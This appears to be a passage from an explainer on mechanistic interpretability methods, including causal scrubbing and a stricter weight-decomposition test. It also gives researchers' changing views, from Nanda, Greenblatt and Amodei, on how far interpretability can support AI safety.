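Causal scrubbing still appears in lists of recommended methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) explains the procedure for researchers who use neural networks to estimate causal effects.

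A stricter, related test is now part of a training method. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into components and requires that, on any input, researchers can remove any combination of the unimportant ones without changing the output. Suppose one component adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as unimportant. Removing just one shifts the logit by 5, so the stricter rule counts both as important. Trying every combination is infeasible, so the method samples some at random and uses an optimiser to search for those that change the output most. The Alignment Research Center had suggested an adversary for causal scrubbing, but it added details to the hypothesis, whereas the optimiser chooses which components to remove.

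Many researchers no longer expect a complete explanation. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and components outside it may handle unusual cases. Nanda, who had argued in 2023 that the gist of a mechanism could be enough, gave up hope of fully reverse-engineering models. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he described interpretability as one useful tool among many for AI safety. He had once thought it had a low chance of being an incredibly big deal, but now thought it had a high chance of being a medium-sized one.

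Greenblatt cited auditing games, where teams try to discover what is wrong with a model, as a practical task that required little understanding. Noticing which individual features were active had been enough. He took this as a sign that weak tools, which researchers could have built quickly, might have worked as well as detailed explanations.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more ambitious. He wrote in 2025 that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track and had a real chance of success, though it had to move fast to keep up with AI. Greenblatt feared that some organisations, particularly Anthropic, were planning to rely on interpretability without having worked out what that would require.
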